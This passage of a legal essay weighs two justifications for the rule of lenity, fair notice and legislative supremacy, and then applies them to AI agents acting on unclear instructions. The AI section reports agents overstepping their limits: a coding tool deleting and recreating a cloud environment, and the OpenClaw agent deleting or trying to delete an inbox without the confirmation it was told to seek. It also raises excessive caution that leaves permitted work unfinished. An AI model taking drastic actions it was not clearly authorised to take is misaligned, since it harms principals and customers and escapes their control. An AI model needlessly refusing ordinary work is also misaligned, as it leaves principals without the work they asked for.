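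### Johnson's major-questions lenity

Johnson's comparison with the major questions doctrine offers a different reason to favour narrow readings: Congress must settle important policy questions in clear words. Johnson finds this reasoning in recent criminal cases where the Supreme Court did not rely on lenity. In *Marinello v. United States* (2018), the government's reading of a tax-obstruction law could have covered someone who paid a babysitter $41 a week in cash without withholding taxes. The Court said that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had intended such a broad law. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the government's reading of an identity-theft statute would have covered lawyers who inflate their hours and waiters who serve a cheaper steak than the one on the bill. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Court refused to read part of a corporate-fraud act as a general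 law against obstructing justice. In each case, the justices worried about how much ordinary or unrelated conduct the broad reading would criminalise.

This argument can be understood in two ways, which answer the symmetry objection differently. It may be a point about evidence. Lawmakers who want to criminalise a large part of everyday life will probably say so, since they do not, in the Court's phrase, "hide elephants in mouseholes". The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* notes that the major questions doctrine is arguably related to this presumption. On this view, the breadth of the government's reading makes it less likely to be correct. A judge who first thought the broad reading 60% likely might lower the figure to 40% after considering the babysitter example. The narrow reading would then be the better one, and a faithful agent would choose it without relying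 on lenity.

Alternatively, the argument may be about authority. Courts would then require clear words even when the broad reading remained more likely, because important decisions belong to Congress. This would add to faithful agency, but the symmetry objection applies again, because refusing to enforce an important law that Congress probably did enact also takes an important decision away from Congress. To answer that objection, Johnson needs to argue that Congress has a duty to define crimes clearly and explain why defendants should not bear the consequences when it fails.

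Neither version covers everything that lenity covers. Besides minor rules like the one about mushrooms, Johnson's doctrine might leave out the sentencing question in *Wooden*, even though the answer changed Wooden's sentence by more than ten years.

### When the legislature may have decided nothing

The symmetry objection assumes that the legislature settled the question one way or the other, but sometimes it did not. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45% chance that the forest statute bans picking mushrooms, a 35% chance that it leaves them out, and a 20% chance that the legislature never settled the matter. The broad reading is more likely than the narrow one, but a conviction would carry out a legislative decision only in the first case, so there is a 55% chance that it would punish the walker without authority. Even a judge who considers a mistaken conviction no worse than a mistaken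 acquittal should therefore acquit.

This argument relies on the principle that an act is legal until the legislature forbids it, not on extra concern for defendants. It can also break ties, because if two readings are equally likely and there is any chance that the legislature chose neither, a conviction is probably unauthorised. Kahan could reply that Congress leaves undecided questions to the courts, so a judge who settles one against the defendant has authority to do so. The dispute about delegation therefore matters most in these cases. If Congress may not delegate the power to define crimes, an undecided question has to end in acquittal.

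But the argument is limited. If the chances were 60%, 30% and 10%, the same judge should convict. Legislative supremacy on its own stops courts from adding to a statute's words, as in *Wiltberger*, and favours the defendant whenever the legislature probably did not make the act a crime. If there is a 60% chance that it did, acquittal is justified only if wrongful punishment is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongful acquittal. The evidence about overrides and the case for accountability make that plausible, but they are unlikely to justify acquittal at 90%. A judge who still acquits must believe that imprisoning one person without authority is worse than letting nine go whom the legislature meant to punish, and that belief rests more on the value of liberty than on respect for the legislature.

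## Cases in which the two justifications give different answers

Fair notice and legislative supremacy usually favour the same defendants, because a statute that fails to warn people that an act is criminal also fails to show that the legislature made it criminal. The two justifications give different answers when the warning comes from someone other than the legislature, or when the evidence of what the legislature decided is somewhere ordinary people would never look.

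For simplicity, suppose that the statute's words in each case below fit the broad and narrow readings equally well. Given even slight forbearance, legislative supremacy then favours the defendant unless something besides the words shows that the legislature chose the broad reading.

### A regulation that warns the public

Suppose the forest service issues a regulation saying that "plant" includes mushrooms and posts it at every gate. A walker who reads it and picks mushrooms anyway has had clear warning, so fair notice is satisfied. But legislative supremacy is not satisfied if the statute itself doesn't ban picking mushrooms, because the forest service is not the legislature and can't create the ban by posting a notice.

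Justice Scalia raised this objection in *Whitman v. United States* (2014). An appeals court had upheld Douglas Whitman's conviction under a securities statute by deferring to the Securities and Exchange Commission's reading of it. Whitman did not ask the Supreme Court to review that point, so Scalia agreed that the Court should not take the case. But in a separate statement, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, he wrote that "legislatures, not executive officers, define crimes". He recalled that when King James I tried to create crimes by proclamation, English judges held in 1611 that he could not. A proclamation gives public notice, so the judges' objection must have been about the king's authority.

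The Supreme Court had taken a different view in a 1995 case about endangered species, when it upheld a regulation that gave a broad meaning to a statute carrying criminal penalties. It dealt with lenity in a footnote, saying that some regulations might give such poor notice that they offend the rule, but that this one did not. On that reasoning, a clear regulation makes up for an unclear statute. Scalia complained that the Court had "brushed the rule of lenity aside".

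The litigation over bump stocks raised the question on a larger scale. A bump stock is an attachment that uses a semi-automatic rifle's recoil to knock the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger, so that the rifle fires almost as fast as some machine guns. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". Possessing a machine gun is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

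According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the federal firearms bureau concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people at a Las Vegas music festival. The bureau reversed itself the next year and gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in.

The government and the D.C. Circuit (2019) disagreed about whether the new rule had changed the law. The government argued that it only explained what the statute had always meant. In that case Congress had banned bump stocks itself, as legislative supremacy requires, but everyone who had relied on the bureau's letters had been committing a felony without fair notice. (The government promised not to prosecute them.) The D.C. Circuit treated the rule as new law, noting that it described owners as acting lawfully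 until the deadline. The court deferred to the rule and refused to suspend it. On that view owners had excellent notice, but the crime had been created by an agency, which is a problem under legislative supremacy.

In *Guedes v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives*, Gorsuch (2020) objected to the bureau's reversal and asked how ordinary citizens could be expected to keep up. His complaint is strong for someone who bought a bump stock after reading one of the bureau's letters, but much weaker for someone who kept one after reading the order to destroy it.

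Michael Cargill had little basis for claiming surprise, since he handed in two bump stocks under protest and then sued. In *Cargill v. Garland* (2023), thirteen of the Fifth Circuit's sixteen judges sided with him, twelve of them on the ground of lenity. The main opinion argued that letting the bureau change the scope of a crime by regulation would give the executive a power that the Constitution reserves to Congress. It also ended with Holmes's passage on fair warning from *McBoyle*, though that concern applies more to earlier owners than to Cargill.

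The Supreme Court affirmed six to three, but it found the statute clear and did not rely on lenity. *Garland v. Cargill* therefore doesn't settle whether a clear regulation can make up for an unclear statute. Justice Samuel Alito remarked that Congress might already have banned bump stocks if the bureau had kept to its earlier view (Roll Call, 2024). That is speculation, since similar bills also stalled in later years, but it fits Price's argument about accountability, because members of Congress have less reason to vote on a ban when an agency has already announced one.

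### An earlier court decision

A court ruling can also give fair notice. Under *Lanier*, a thirty-year-old ruling that truffles are plants would be enough. It would not satisfy legislative supremacy, because judges, like the forest service, have no power to create the crime.

In practice most judges would have to follow the old decision, so the walker would win only before a court that was free to reconsider it. The prosecutor might argue that the legislature has accepted the ruling by leaving it alone for thirty years. The legislature's silence is weak evidence of acceptance if, as Christiansen and Eskridge found, legislators seldom act on behalf of defendants. Still, a court may reasonably want to keep the law stable, and neither justification for lenity accounts for that.

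The answers change if the earlier decision was wrong in the walker's favour. Suppose a court had held that mushrooms are *not* plants, the walker relied on that decision, and a higher court then finds convincing proof that the legislature meant to include them. Legislative supremacy gives no reason to acquit, since the legislature did make the act a crime, but fair notice gives a strong one, because the walker checked the law and a court had misstated it. People who bought bump stocks relying on the bureau's letters would have been in much the same position if the government had been right about the statute. The kind of excuse Nam proposes, which acquits the person without changing the statute's meaning, would suit them well.

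### Committee reports that nobody reads

Now suppose there is no regulation and no earlier decision, but the committee that drafted the forest statute wrote in its report that "plant" includes mushrooms. A walker could not reasonably be expected to find the report, so a judge who cares about notice should ignore it. A judge who wants to carry out the legislature's decision should rely on it, because it is the best evidence of what the legislature decided.

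Whether legislative supremacy requires a conviction depends on what counts as the legislature's decision. The full legislature voted on the statute, not the report, so a textualist can say that the committee's view never became law. Alito made a similar distinction in *Garland v. Cargill*. He had "little doubt" that the Congress that passed the machine-gun law would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he thought the text was clear and had to be followed (quoted in the Federalist Society's *Cargill v. Garland*). For a judge who takes this view, both justifications favour the walker, and they conflict only for judges who treat committee reports as evidence of what a statute means.

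The two justifications agree when the legislative history favours the defendant. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a commercial fisherman who had thrown undersized grouper overboard was charged under a law aimed at document shredding, and faced up to twenty years in prison for destroying a "tangible object". Shadgett cites research indicating that Congress meant the provision to cover only documents. Using that evidence to narrow the statute respects Congress's decision and exposes nobody to unexpected punishment.

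### A defendant who took legal advice

Suppose a walker asks a lawyer whether picking mushrooms is a crime. The lawyer says that a court is as likely to convict as to acquit, and the walker picks them anyway. The walker cannot claim to be surprised by a conviction. If fair notice protects people only from actual surprise, it allows the court to convict.

But the usual test is what a person of ordinary intelligence could have learned from the law, not what this defendant knew. Under that test the walker should still go free, because the lawyer could say only that the law was uncertain. This seems the better view. If advice about a risk counted against the person who sought it, cautious people would be worse off than careless ones and would have a reason not to seek advice. Shadgett raises the opposite problem of whether it would be fair to apply a more forgiving standard to defendants who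 can prove that they read the statute. Courts avoid both problems by ignoring what the individual knew.

A court can still consider the kind of reader a statute addresses. A large company deciding whether to destroy documents will probably consult lawyers first. Shadgett would therefore let courts develop different standards for white-collar statutes, under which a company might lose a case that a fisherman would win.

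None of this matters under legislative supremacy. The walker's conversation with a lawyer is not evidence of what the legislature enacted, and it does not give the court power to punish conduct the legislature did not make a crime.

### Wicked conduct outside a doubtful statute

In *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), California's highest court had to decide whether killing a viable fetus was murder of a "human being". *Fair Notice About Fair Notice* (2012), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, recounts that Keeler learned his former wife was pregnant by another man, said he meant to destroy the fetus, and kneed her in the stomach, fracturing its skull. The court held that the murder statute did not apply, partly because of the need for fair warning.

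Keeler knew he was doing something terrible and that the law would punish the attack. His only plausible complaint about notice was that he could not have known he faced a charge of murder rather than just assault. That complaint has some force, since people are entitled to notice of the penalty as well as the crime, but a clearer statute probably would not have changed what he did. The unsigned *Harvard Law Review* note that criticised the notice argument would keep lenity only where a broad reading could make innocent conduct criminal. That limit seems natural if notice is the only reason for the rule.

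Legislative supremacy supports no such limit, and the obvious precedent is *Wiltberger*, where the Court refused to extend a statute to cover a killing. Judges may need that restraint most in cases like these because, as Shadgett notes, appellate judges face a strong temptation to read new meaning into a statute when a plainly guilty person might otherwise escape. The dissenters in the Fifth Circuit accused the majority of using lenity to "legalize an instrument of mass murder". The majority answered that defining crimes clearly was Congress's responsibility.

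When a court declines to extend a statute, one defendant escapes the heavier charge, but the legislature can change the law for later cases. California's legislature amended the murder statute to cover a fetus in the same year that the court decided *Keeler*.

### A legislature that abolishes lenity

In *Keeler*, the court was also under a direct order from the legislature, because California's penal code abolishes strict construction and instructs courts to give its provisions their fair import. The court quoted that instruction and then insisted that a criminal statute must be explicit enough to warn people.

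Other state courts have been similarly evasive. *Fair Notice About Fair Notice* counts eleven states whose legislatures have explicitly barred lenity, and finds that most state supreme courts still invoke it when it suits them. In 1983 an Arizona appeals court acknowledged that a statute had abolished strict construction and, in the same sentence, resolved a doubt in the defendant's favour. In 2002 California's highest court tried to reconcile its cases by saying it favours defendants only when it can do no more than guess what a statute means. The comment argues that California courts have applied the rule to statutes that were much less unclear than that.

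If legislative supremacy means doing what the legislature wants, courts should obey these orders. Elhauge calls lenity a default rule that a legislature may opt out of, and Jacob Scott argues that such canons are judge-made law, which a statute can always replace.

The answer changes if the legislature has a duty to define crimes itself, as Johnson maintains. Barrett's defence of canons depends on the legislature's power to rewrite the statute. A legislature that uses this power to add mushrooms to the forest statute after an acquittal has told everyone what is criminal and has voted on it, but one that orders courts to read every criminal statute broadly has done neither and has left judges to decide about mushrooms. A clause that applies to one statute, like the one in the federal racketeering law, falls between the two. Shadgett accepts that such a clause could limit which readings of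 that statute count as reasonable, but thinks it unclear whether Congress could abolish lenity altogether.

Fair notice also gives a divided answer. A published instruction to read statutes broadly is a kind of warning, and the *Yale* comment argues that people who know their courts will read criminal laws broadly may be better informed than people who cannot predict how their courts will read them. It therefore recommends that judges state openly whether they are following the legislature's instruction. But no statute can remove due process protection against hopelessly vague laws and, under *Bouie*, against unforeseeable readings.

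The most defensible position is probably that a legislature may abolish the extra caution that lenity adds to ordinary interpretation, but not the minimum notice that the constitution requires. Anyone who thinks the legislature may not delegate the definition of crimes will deny that it may abolish even the extra caution.

### The results compared

The table assumes, as before, that the statute's words fit both readings equally well.

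| Case | Fair notice | Legislative supremacy |
|---|---|---|
| A regulation adopted the broad reading before the act | Convict | Acquit, unless the legislature validly let the agency define the crime |
| A court adopted the broad reading before the act | Convict | Acquit, if the court is free to reconsider |
| A court or agency had said the act was legal, but other evidence proves that the legislature banned it | Acquit | Convict |
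| Only committee reports support the broad reading | Acquit | Convict, or acquit if only the enacted words count |
| The defendant knew the risk from a lawyer | Acquit, if the test is what an ordinary reader could learn | Acquit |
| The act was plainly wicked | Convict, unless the penalty was unclear | Acquit |
| The legislature has abolished lenity | Acquit only if the law is hopelessly vague or the reading unforeseeable | Obey, unless the legislature must define crimes itself |

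Legislative supremacy protects more defendants than fair notice does when the warning came from someone without power to make the law, but fewer when the legislature did make the act a crime and the public had no reasonable way to find out.

### Whether the two justifications conflict

Romantz thinks the two justifications conflict, and traces the conflict to Justice Frankfurter's opinion in *United States v. Universal C.I.T. Credit Corp.* (1952). The government had charged a company with 32 violations of a wage law, many of them counted week by week. Frankfurter ruled for the company, but he also said that courts could use all relevant evidence of Congress's purpose to resolve an ambiguity. He borrowed Marshall's phrase that a judge looking for the legislature's design "seizes every thing from which aid can be derived". Marshall wrote this in 1805, in a case about whether judges may consult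 a statute's title, not about lenity. Later courts turned the phrase into a test that judges must satisfy before they apply the rule. Romantz argues that once judges have used every source to discover what Congress meant, they declare the ambiguity resolved and never ask whether the public had warning. He wants courts to weigh both fair notice and legislative supremacy.

Storzillo (2026) makes a similar complaint in discussing the bump-stock rule, and adds that lenity has become rare and mostly confined to dissents because courts have failed to balance the two functions.

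This history is persuasive, but it slightly misplaces the conflict. Frankfurter put faithful agency ahead of fair notice, and forbearance lost influence at the same time. A judge who practiced forbearance would also hesitate to convict based on a committee report that made the broad reading only slightly more likely. In most of the cases in the table, legislative supremacy with forbearance favors the defendant at least as much as fair notice does.

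Shadgett would serve both values by abandoning the two-step method. The best meaning of a criminal statute would instead be the most lenient reading its words can reasonably support, so that ordinary people could know in advance what is a crime and how severe the penalty might be. Judges would focus on the text, because the public cannot easily consult much else.

Shadgett developed this proposal after considering three others. The first, which draws on work by Scalia and the legal scholar Shon Hopwood, would turn lenity into a clear-statement rule. The second, which Kavanaugh suggested in a 2016 article before joining the Supreme Court, would have judges first find a statute's best meaning and then consider openly whether some other value justifies departing from it. Shadgett doubts that many judges would reject a meaning they had just called the best. The third, proposed by the law professor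 Anita Krishnakumar, would read the words in some kinds of statute, including criminal ones, as covering only typical examples, so that "vehicle" would cover cars and trucks but not airplanes. Shadgett objects that this could hurt defendants when the word appears in an exception to a crime, since a narrower exception leaves more conduct punishable.

The single inquiry works well if it means that the state must satisfy both justifications before it can punish. Both walkers would then go free, the one who ignored the sign at the gate for lack of legislative authority and the one who could not have known about the committee report for lack of notice. The inquiry works less well when the two justifications support opposite results under the same text. If professional readers of a securities law would understand a term broadly, Shadgett would let the court consider that, even though the words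 could also have a narrower meaning. Fair notice then counts against the defendant, and the formula doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Shadgett also concedes that "reasonably" may be as open to manipulation as "ambiguous", but thinks surveys of ordinary readers could at least test a judge's answer.

Most judges cite both justifications without ranking them. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), two men who had robbed a series of petrol stations in Texas challenged a law that added long sentences for using a gun in a "crime of violence". The Supreme Court struck down part of the definition as too vague, and refused to save it by adopting the government's new reading. Gorsuch wrote for the majority that lenity rests on both of Marshall's grounds from *Wiltberger*, but he described the "rights of individuals" that Marshall had mentioned as rights to fair notice, which Marshall had not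 done. This turned the old idea of tenderness into a modern principle of due process, and let the Court present notice and legislative power as paired from the start. The Court didn't have to choose between them, since both counted against the government's reading.

### Which justification better explains the decisions

Legislative supremacy explains more of how courts use lenity than fair notice does. Courts apply lenity to defendants who knew they were doing wrong, and the Fifth Circuit applied it for a man who had read the government's warning and obeyed it. As Scalia pointed out in *Whitman*, they also apply it in civil cases when the same statute has criminal uses, even though nobody in the case may be facing punishment. A rule about warning individuals would not cover all these cases, but a rule about what the legislature has made criminal would, because a statute has to mean the same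 thing for everyone. Judges' willingness to consult committee reports before turning to lenity is also easier to explain as a search for what Congress decided than as concern for what the public could have known.

Two practices fit fair notice better than legislative supremacy. Courts let earlier judicial decisions settle what a statute covers, even though judges have no authority to create crimes, and many state courts still read statutes in defendants' favor after their legislatures have told them not to. Swain argues that the separation of powers remains a persuasive basis for lenity, even if the rule sometimes defeats what the legislature wanted, because the rule restrains judges. This may explain why a court would resist an order to read statutes broadly, but the California court in *Keeler* justified its resistance by appealing to due process.

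## Which justification applies to an AI agent reading an unclear instruction

AI agents, like judges, have to act on unclear words that someone else wrote. These agents are programs, built on language models, that can send email, change databases or publish posts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt observes that an agent's instructions and authority are often, if not always, open to interpretation. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform but doesn't say what to sell or how much money to risk, so the agent has to use its discretion.

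An agent's choice most resembles a judge's when one reading of an instruction, the drastic reading, would have the agent take more actions that are harmful or hard to undo. The justifications for lenity may give the agent a reason to avoid the drastic reading, but that depends on which party in a criminal case the agent resembles, and there are two plausible answers.

### The agent as court and the agent as citizen

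On one view, the agent is like a court, its principal is like the legislature, and the people its actions affect are like the defendant. The comparison works because an agent, like a judge, has power over other people and gets that power from someone else's words. It is weaker on procedure. A court rules in public after the act, once both sides have spoken, and a higher court can reverse it. An agent usually decides before the act, hears only from its principal, and then carries out its own decision.

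On the other view, the agent is in the citizen's position and must stay within the principal's rule, as the walker must stay within the forest statute. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, treat agents this way in relation to actual law. They argue that developers should build agents that refuse to break certain laws, but leave open how such an agent should act when the law is unclear. It could rely on its own judgment, but an agent with unorthodox legal opinions might then threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing, at least intuitively, for the agent to predict how a court would rule.

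If courts give defendants the benefit of the doubt, an agent that predicts their rulings will expect an acquittal whenever a criminal statute is unclear, and may conclude that doubtful conduct is lawful. That conclusion, which O'Keefe et al. do not propose, looks like a mistake. A court acquits in such cases because it would otherwise punish someone without clear authority, but an agent that is still deciding whether to act doesn't punish anyone by holding back.

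### Grants of authority and prohibitions

Criminal statutes are mostly prohibitions, so lawyers can usually describe lenity as reading a statute narrowly. A principal's instructions also include grants of authority, which permit or direct the agent to do something. A narrow reading leaves the agent free to do more if the instruction is a prohibition, but less if it is a grant.

Criminal law has a small version of the same problem. In *The Rule of Lenity and Affirmative Defenses* (2024), Seitz argues that lenity should extend to justifications such as self-defence, which make otherwise criminal conduct lawful. To favour the defendant, a court has to read a justification *broadly*. Seitz therefore defines lenity by whom it favours. On this definition, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt if a court cannot tell whether the legislature has expressly condemned an act on the community's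 behalf.

If Seitz is right, anyone who applies lenity to AI agents should first ask who should get the benefit of the doubt. The table shows how to read an unclear instruction under each answer, assuming that the people affected are better off if the agent does less.

| Whom the doubt favours | Unclear grant of authority | Unclear prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The people affected (agent as court) | Read narrowly, so the agent does less | Read broadly, so the agent does less |
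| The agent (agent as citizen) | Read broadly, so the agent does more | Read narrowly, so the agent does more |

### "Remove the inactive accounts"

Suppose the marketing manager of an online shop tells an agent, "Remove the inactive accounts." The agent finds 4,000 customers who haven't logged in for a year. It could take them off the mailing list, which someone can reverse in a minute, or it could delete their accounts, including their order histories and unspent gift credit. The conversation may make the meaning clear. If the manager has just complained about the cost of sending email, "remove" probably means unsubscribe. If they were discussing a new limit on stored data, it probably means delete. But suppose the agent still has real doubt after considering this context.

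If the agent is like a court, it resolves the doubt in the customers' favour, so it reads the grant narrowly and only unsubscribes them. The narrow reading is as easy to identify here as it was with the mushrooms, because deleting an account stops its email and does more besides.

If the agent is like a citizen, the doubt is resolved in its favour, and it may delete the accounts. This is hard to defend, because lenity is supposed to stop people from losing their liberty over doubtful words, and here doubtful words would give the agent power over other people's records.

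Treating the agent as a court also has a problem, because the agent may not know what would protect the people affected. If the 4,000 customers had all asked the company to erase their data, keeping the accounts would harm them. A criminal court doesn't have this problem, since it can safely assume that the defendant wants to be acquitted.

Agents have already taken drastic steps of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes a 13-hour outage caused when an Amazon coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. The article argues that people should ask what level of authorisation such a tool was operating under, rather than who gave it too much authority. If an engineer had only asked the tool to fix a fault, it would take a very broad reading of "fix" to include destroying the environment.

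### "Do not contact customers about the outage"

Suppose the shop's payment system fails, and the manager tells the agent that handles its messages, "Do not contact customers about the outage." The agent can also post on the company's public account. On the narrow reading, the instruction bans only writing to or phoning customers, so the agent may publish a post. On the broad reading, it bans anything meant to reach customers, including a post.

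The manager could sensibly have meant either. Perhaps the manager wanted to avoid sending 50,000 emails about a fault that will last an hour, in which case a short public notice would be welcome. Or the company's lawyers may still be finding out whether card details have leaked, in which case a post could do serious damage, and nobody can take it back once people have copied it.

If the agent is like a citizen, lenity allows the post, because the prohibition didn't clearly cover it. A human employee who published it could reasonably make the same argument at a disciplinary hearing.

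If the agent is like a court, it should favour the people affected, but their interests conflict. Customers who don't know about the fault may pay twice, while a premature announcement may hurt the company and alarm people for no reason. The better argument for staying silent is based on the manager's control over the decision rather than the customers' welfare, since the manager can still order a post ten minutes later.

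*Law-Following AI 3*, a forum post by Cullen O'Keefe, recommends strict readings in one hypothetical case, where two leading AI companies want to share their profits in return for common safety measures, but each worries that the other's agents will find ways around the deal. O'Keefe suggests a term that resolves any ambiguity in favour of more constraints on the agents and their principals. For an agent in the citizen's position, this is the reverse of lenity. It seems fair because the companies accept the term in advance and need it to trust each other. A principal could adopt a similar rule by telling its agent to treat doubtful acts as forbidden, but most principals have not done so.

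### Canons that writers have proposed for AI systems

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of building legal ideas into AI and suggests that canons of interpretation could help a system deal with ambiguity in the law or in its developer's written principles. A LessWrong post, *Is AI Alignment Missing an Interpretive Layer*, proposes a hierarchy for each professional field, with broad principles at the top, then the field's norms, then agreed definitions. Separate software could enforce the hierarchy only at certain moments, such as when the model is about to make a significant decision. Selective enforcement would suit drastic readings of an instruction, although the post doesn't discuss lenity.

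In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its AI model Claude and asked five other models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and told the models to follow one of twelve interpretive strategies, most of them based on legal canons. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models were given no strategy.

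He and his colleagues also asked the models to read the rules narrowly, by their wording, and broadly, by their purpose. When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, a model given no guidance usually gave the same verdict as the broad reading. The models date from 2024 and 2025, are much weaker than today's, and were judging text rather than taking actions. But an agent with the same habit would be strict about the post and bold about deleting accounts, so it would not be consistently cautious or reckless.

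These proposals mainly concern consistency, which almost any fixed canon would improve. They do not settle whether an agent should resolve doubts in favour of the people a drastic step would hurt. Any argument for doing so must rest on an analogy with the justifications for lenity.

### Fair notice for the agent

If the agent is like a citizen, it might seem entitled to fair notice. The usual objection to the fair notice justification, that nobody reads statutes, doesn't apply because an agent normally reads every word of its instructions before acting.

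An agent may no longer have an instruction it once read, as Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, discovered in February 2026. Yue had connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. According to Goldman (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but in the real one the agent ignored the instruction and deleted everything, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says more cautiously that the agent tried to delete emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a process that condenses the record of a long task, and that the agent lost the instruction as a result. Lenity would not have helped, because the instruction was clear.

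The more serious difficulty is that an agent doesn't face punishment in the ordinary sense. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that AI agents by default lack the fear of imprisonment, and many of the other incentives, that lead people to follow the law. A developer may retrain an agent or shut it down after a bad mistake, which might matter morally if AI systems have interests of their own. But retraining is meant to correct the system, not to express a community's condemnation. Even if retraining an agent for a reasonable mistake were unfair, that would support only an excuse like the one Nam proposes for defendants. The developer could decline to hold the mistake against the agent without changing what the instruction meant.

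An agent also has little freedom of its own for fair notice to protect. A cautious walker who leaves mushrooms that may be legal to pick bears the loss personally, but when an agent decides not to publish a post, any loss falls on the principal and perhaps the customers.

### Fair notice for the principal and the customers

The principal has a better claim to notice, although in criminal law the author of the words isn't the one who needs a warning. A manager who types "remove" knows what they meant but not how the agent will interpret it. Kolt points out that an agent may read an instruction from a significantly different perspective than the principal. The disagreements that He and colleagues found suggest that even a manager who has learned how one model reads instructions could be surprised by another.

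In *The Major Questions Doctrine*, Ray (2024) similarly defends the requirement of clear words by arguing that it ensures Congress knows what it is delegating to agencies and so can control it. The same reasoning applies to a manager, who can control an agent only by knowing how much authority an instruction gives it.

But notice to the principal doesn't by itself favour the narrow reading. A manager who wanted the accounts deleted will be surprised to find them still there. Any convention would prevent surprises for a manager who knew about it, even a convention that "remove" always means delete. The narrow reading is better for managers who don't know the convention because it makes their mistakes less harmful, just as lenity reduces the harm of a wrong guess for a walker without a lawyer.

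The customers never see the instruction, so a clearer one would give them no more warning. "Permanently delete every account that nobody has used for a year" would surprise them just as much as "remove the inactive accounts". The company could warn them by email or in its terms of service, and perhaps it should, but its reason to do so doesn't depend on how clear the instruction is. Such a warning also wouldn't tell the agent what the manager had decided. Customers may know that the company sometimes deletes idle accounts even though the manager has not chosen to delete theirs.

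### Who decides on a drastic step

Legislative supremacy is easier to apply to agents. The company decides whether to delete 4,000 accounts, and the manager is entitled to make that decision on its behalf. If the manager has decided to delete them, the agent only carries out that decision, but if the manager has not, an agent that infers permission from an unclear word is making the decision itself.

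The agent may be right that the manager would have said "delete" if asked, but the manager hasn't said it. Holmes refused to act on the same kind of speculation in *McBoyle*.

The closest legal comparison for an unclear grant of authority is the major questions doctrine, not lenity, because the doctrine governs statutes that delegate power (Robe 2026, *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine*). An agent that relies on an unclear instruction to delete accounts resembles a regulator that claims the power to make a major policy decision. The regulator must point to clear authorisation from Congress, so the agent should need clear authorisation from its principal.

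Courts have recently enforced the clear-statement requirement more firmly than lenity. *New Grounds for Lenity* (2025) observes that criminal defendants have increasingly lost the benefit of the doubt as textualism has risen, while the Supreme Court has increasingly required clear statements before it accepts an agency's claim to power. Existing law therefore gives more support to reading grants of authority to an AI agent narrowly than the weakness of lenity alone would suggest.

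Johnson ascribes to Congress a duty to define crimes, but a manager has no similar duty to define tasks, and people use agents partly to avoid spelling everything out. Kolt (2026) treats discretionary authority as one of the main problems that AI agents raise, but an agent without any discretion would be useless for a task like earning $1 million. Kahan's objection that lenity stops Congress from delegating is therefore stronger when the rule is applied to agents. The principal's authority can justify lenity only as a default, which the principal may set aside by saying, for example, "Delete whatever you think we don't need."

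It is less clear how much a vaguer permission should cover. After Yue's agent deleted the emails, someone suggested that the agent might also have been told to be proactive. Yue replied that all such instructions found in its files had already been removed. Even if one had remained, it would have been like the clause telling courts to read the racketeering law liberally. It would have shown that the principal valued initiative, but would have been weak evidence of a decision to delete an inbox.

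A principal's power to permit also has limits. The shop can risk its own sales records, but it owes the unspent gift credit to its customers. A manager who says "use your judgment" has not obtained the customers' consent to losing that credit.

The symmetry objection applies to agents too. If the manager wanted the accounts deleted, an agent that only unsubscribes the customers has not carried out the order. So when the manager probably meant deletion, respect for the manager's authority favours the milder reading only if wrongly deleting accounts is worse than wrongly keeping them.

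### Whether the two mistakes are equally bad

For many instructions, the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes is larger and easier to see than in criminal law. If the agent only unsubscribed the customers, the manager can correct it in a minute by writing "I meant delete them." If the agent wrongly deleted the accounts and there is no backup, nobody can restore them. Even an agent that is 90% sure the manager meant deletion should therefore choose the milder reading, or ask.

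Scalia's inertia argument is also stronger for an AI agent. A manager can correct an agent's narrow reading almost immediately, whereas Congress took almost a year to reverse the result in *Santos*, which was fast by its standards. The customers are in a worse position than the defendants Scalia had in mind, because defendants can argue their case in court, while the customers don't know that the agent is making a decision.

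However, the size of the difference depends on the action. If the shop can restore deleted accounts with one click, the two mistakes are about equally serious, and the agent should follow the more likely reading. Other instructions have no drastic reading. An agent told to tidy up the headings in a document has no reason to change as few of them as possible. If it read every grant narrowly, it would leave much of its work unfinished, and its principal would have to keep repeating requests. The argument therefore supports caution about drastic readings, not a general rule that agents should read grants narrowly.

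The narrow reading is sometimes more dangerous. During a cyberattack, a security manager might tell an agent to "isolate the infected machines". The agent could block only their internet access or also disconnect them from the office network. If it wrongly chooses the narrow reading, the attack may spread to other machines and destroy data, whereas someone can reconnect the machines in a few minutes if the broad reading turns out to be wrong. An agent that had learned lenity as "when in doubt, do less" would make the worse choice.

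The number of people who use the same model also matters. A single instruction usually concerns one task, whereas a Supreme Court ruling settles what a statute means for everyone. But a model that tends to read "remove" as "delete" may make the same mistake for thousands of principals. O'Keefe et al. have a similar worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of all law-following agents. Excessive caution would spread in the same way, and thousands of small delays could add up to a lot of lost time. A developer who discovers either habit can correct it, but that won't restore accounts the agents have already deleted.

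## How agency law, developers' rules and experiments bear on the analogy

Agency law had rules for how agents should read unclear instructions long before anyone built an AI agent. It governs people who act on behalf of others, so it deals directly with an agent who has to decide what a principal's instruction permits. These rules are a closer comparison for AI agents than criminal law is, even though a program is not a person and so isn't an agent in the legal sense.

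### Actual authority

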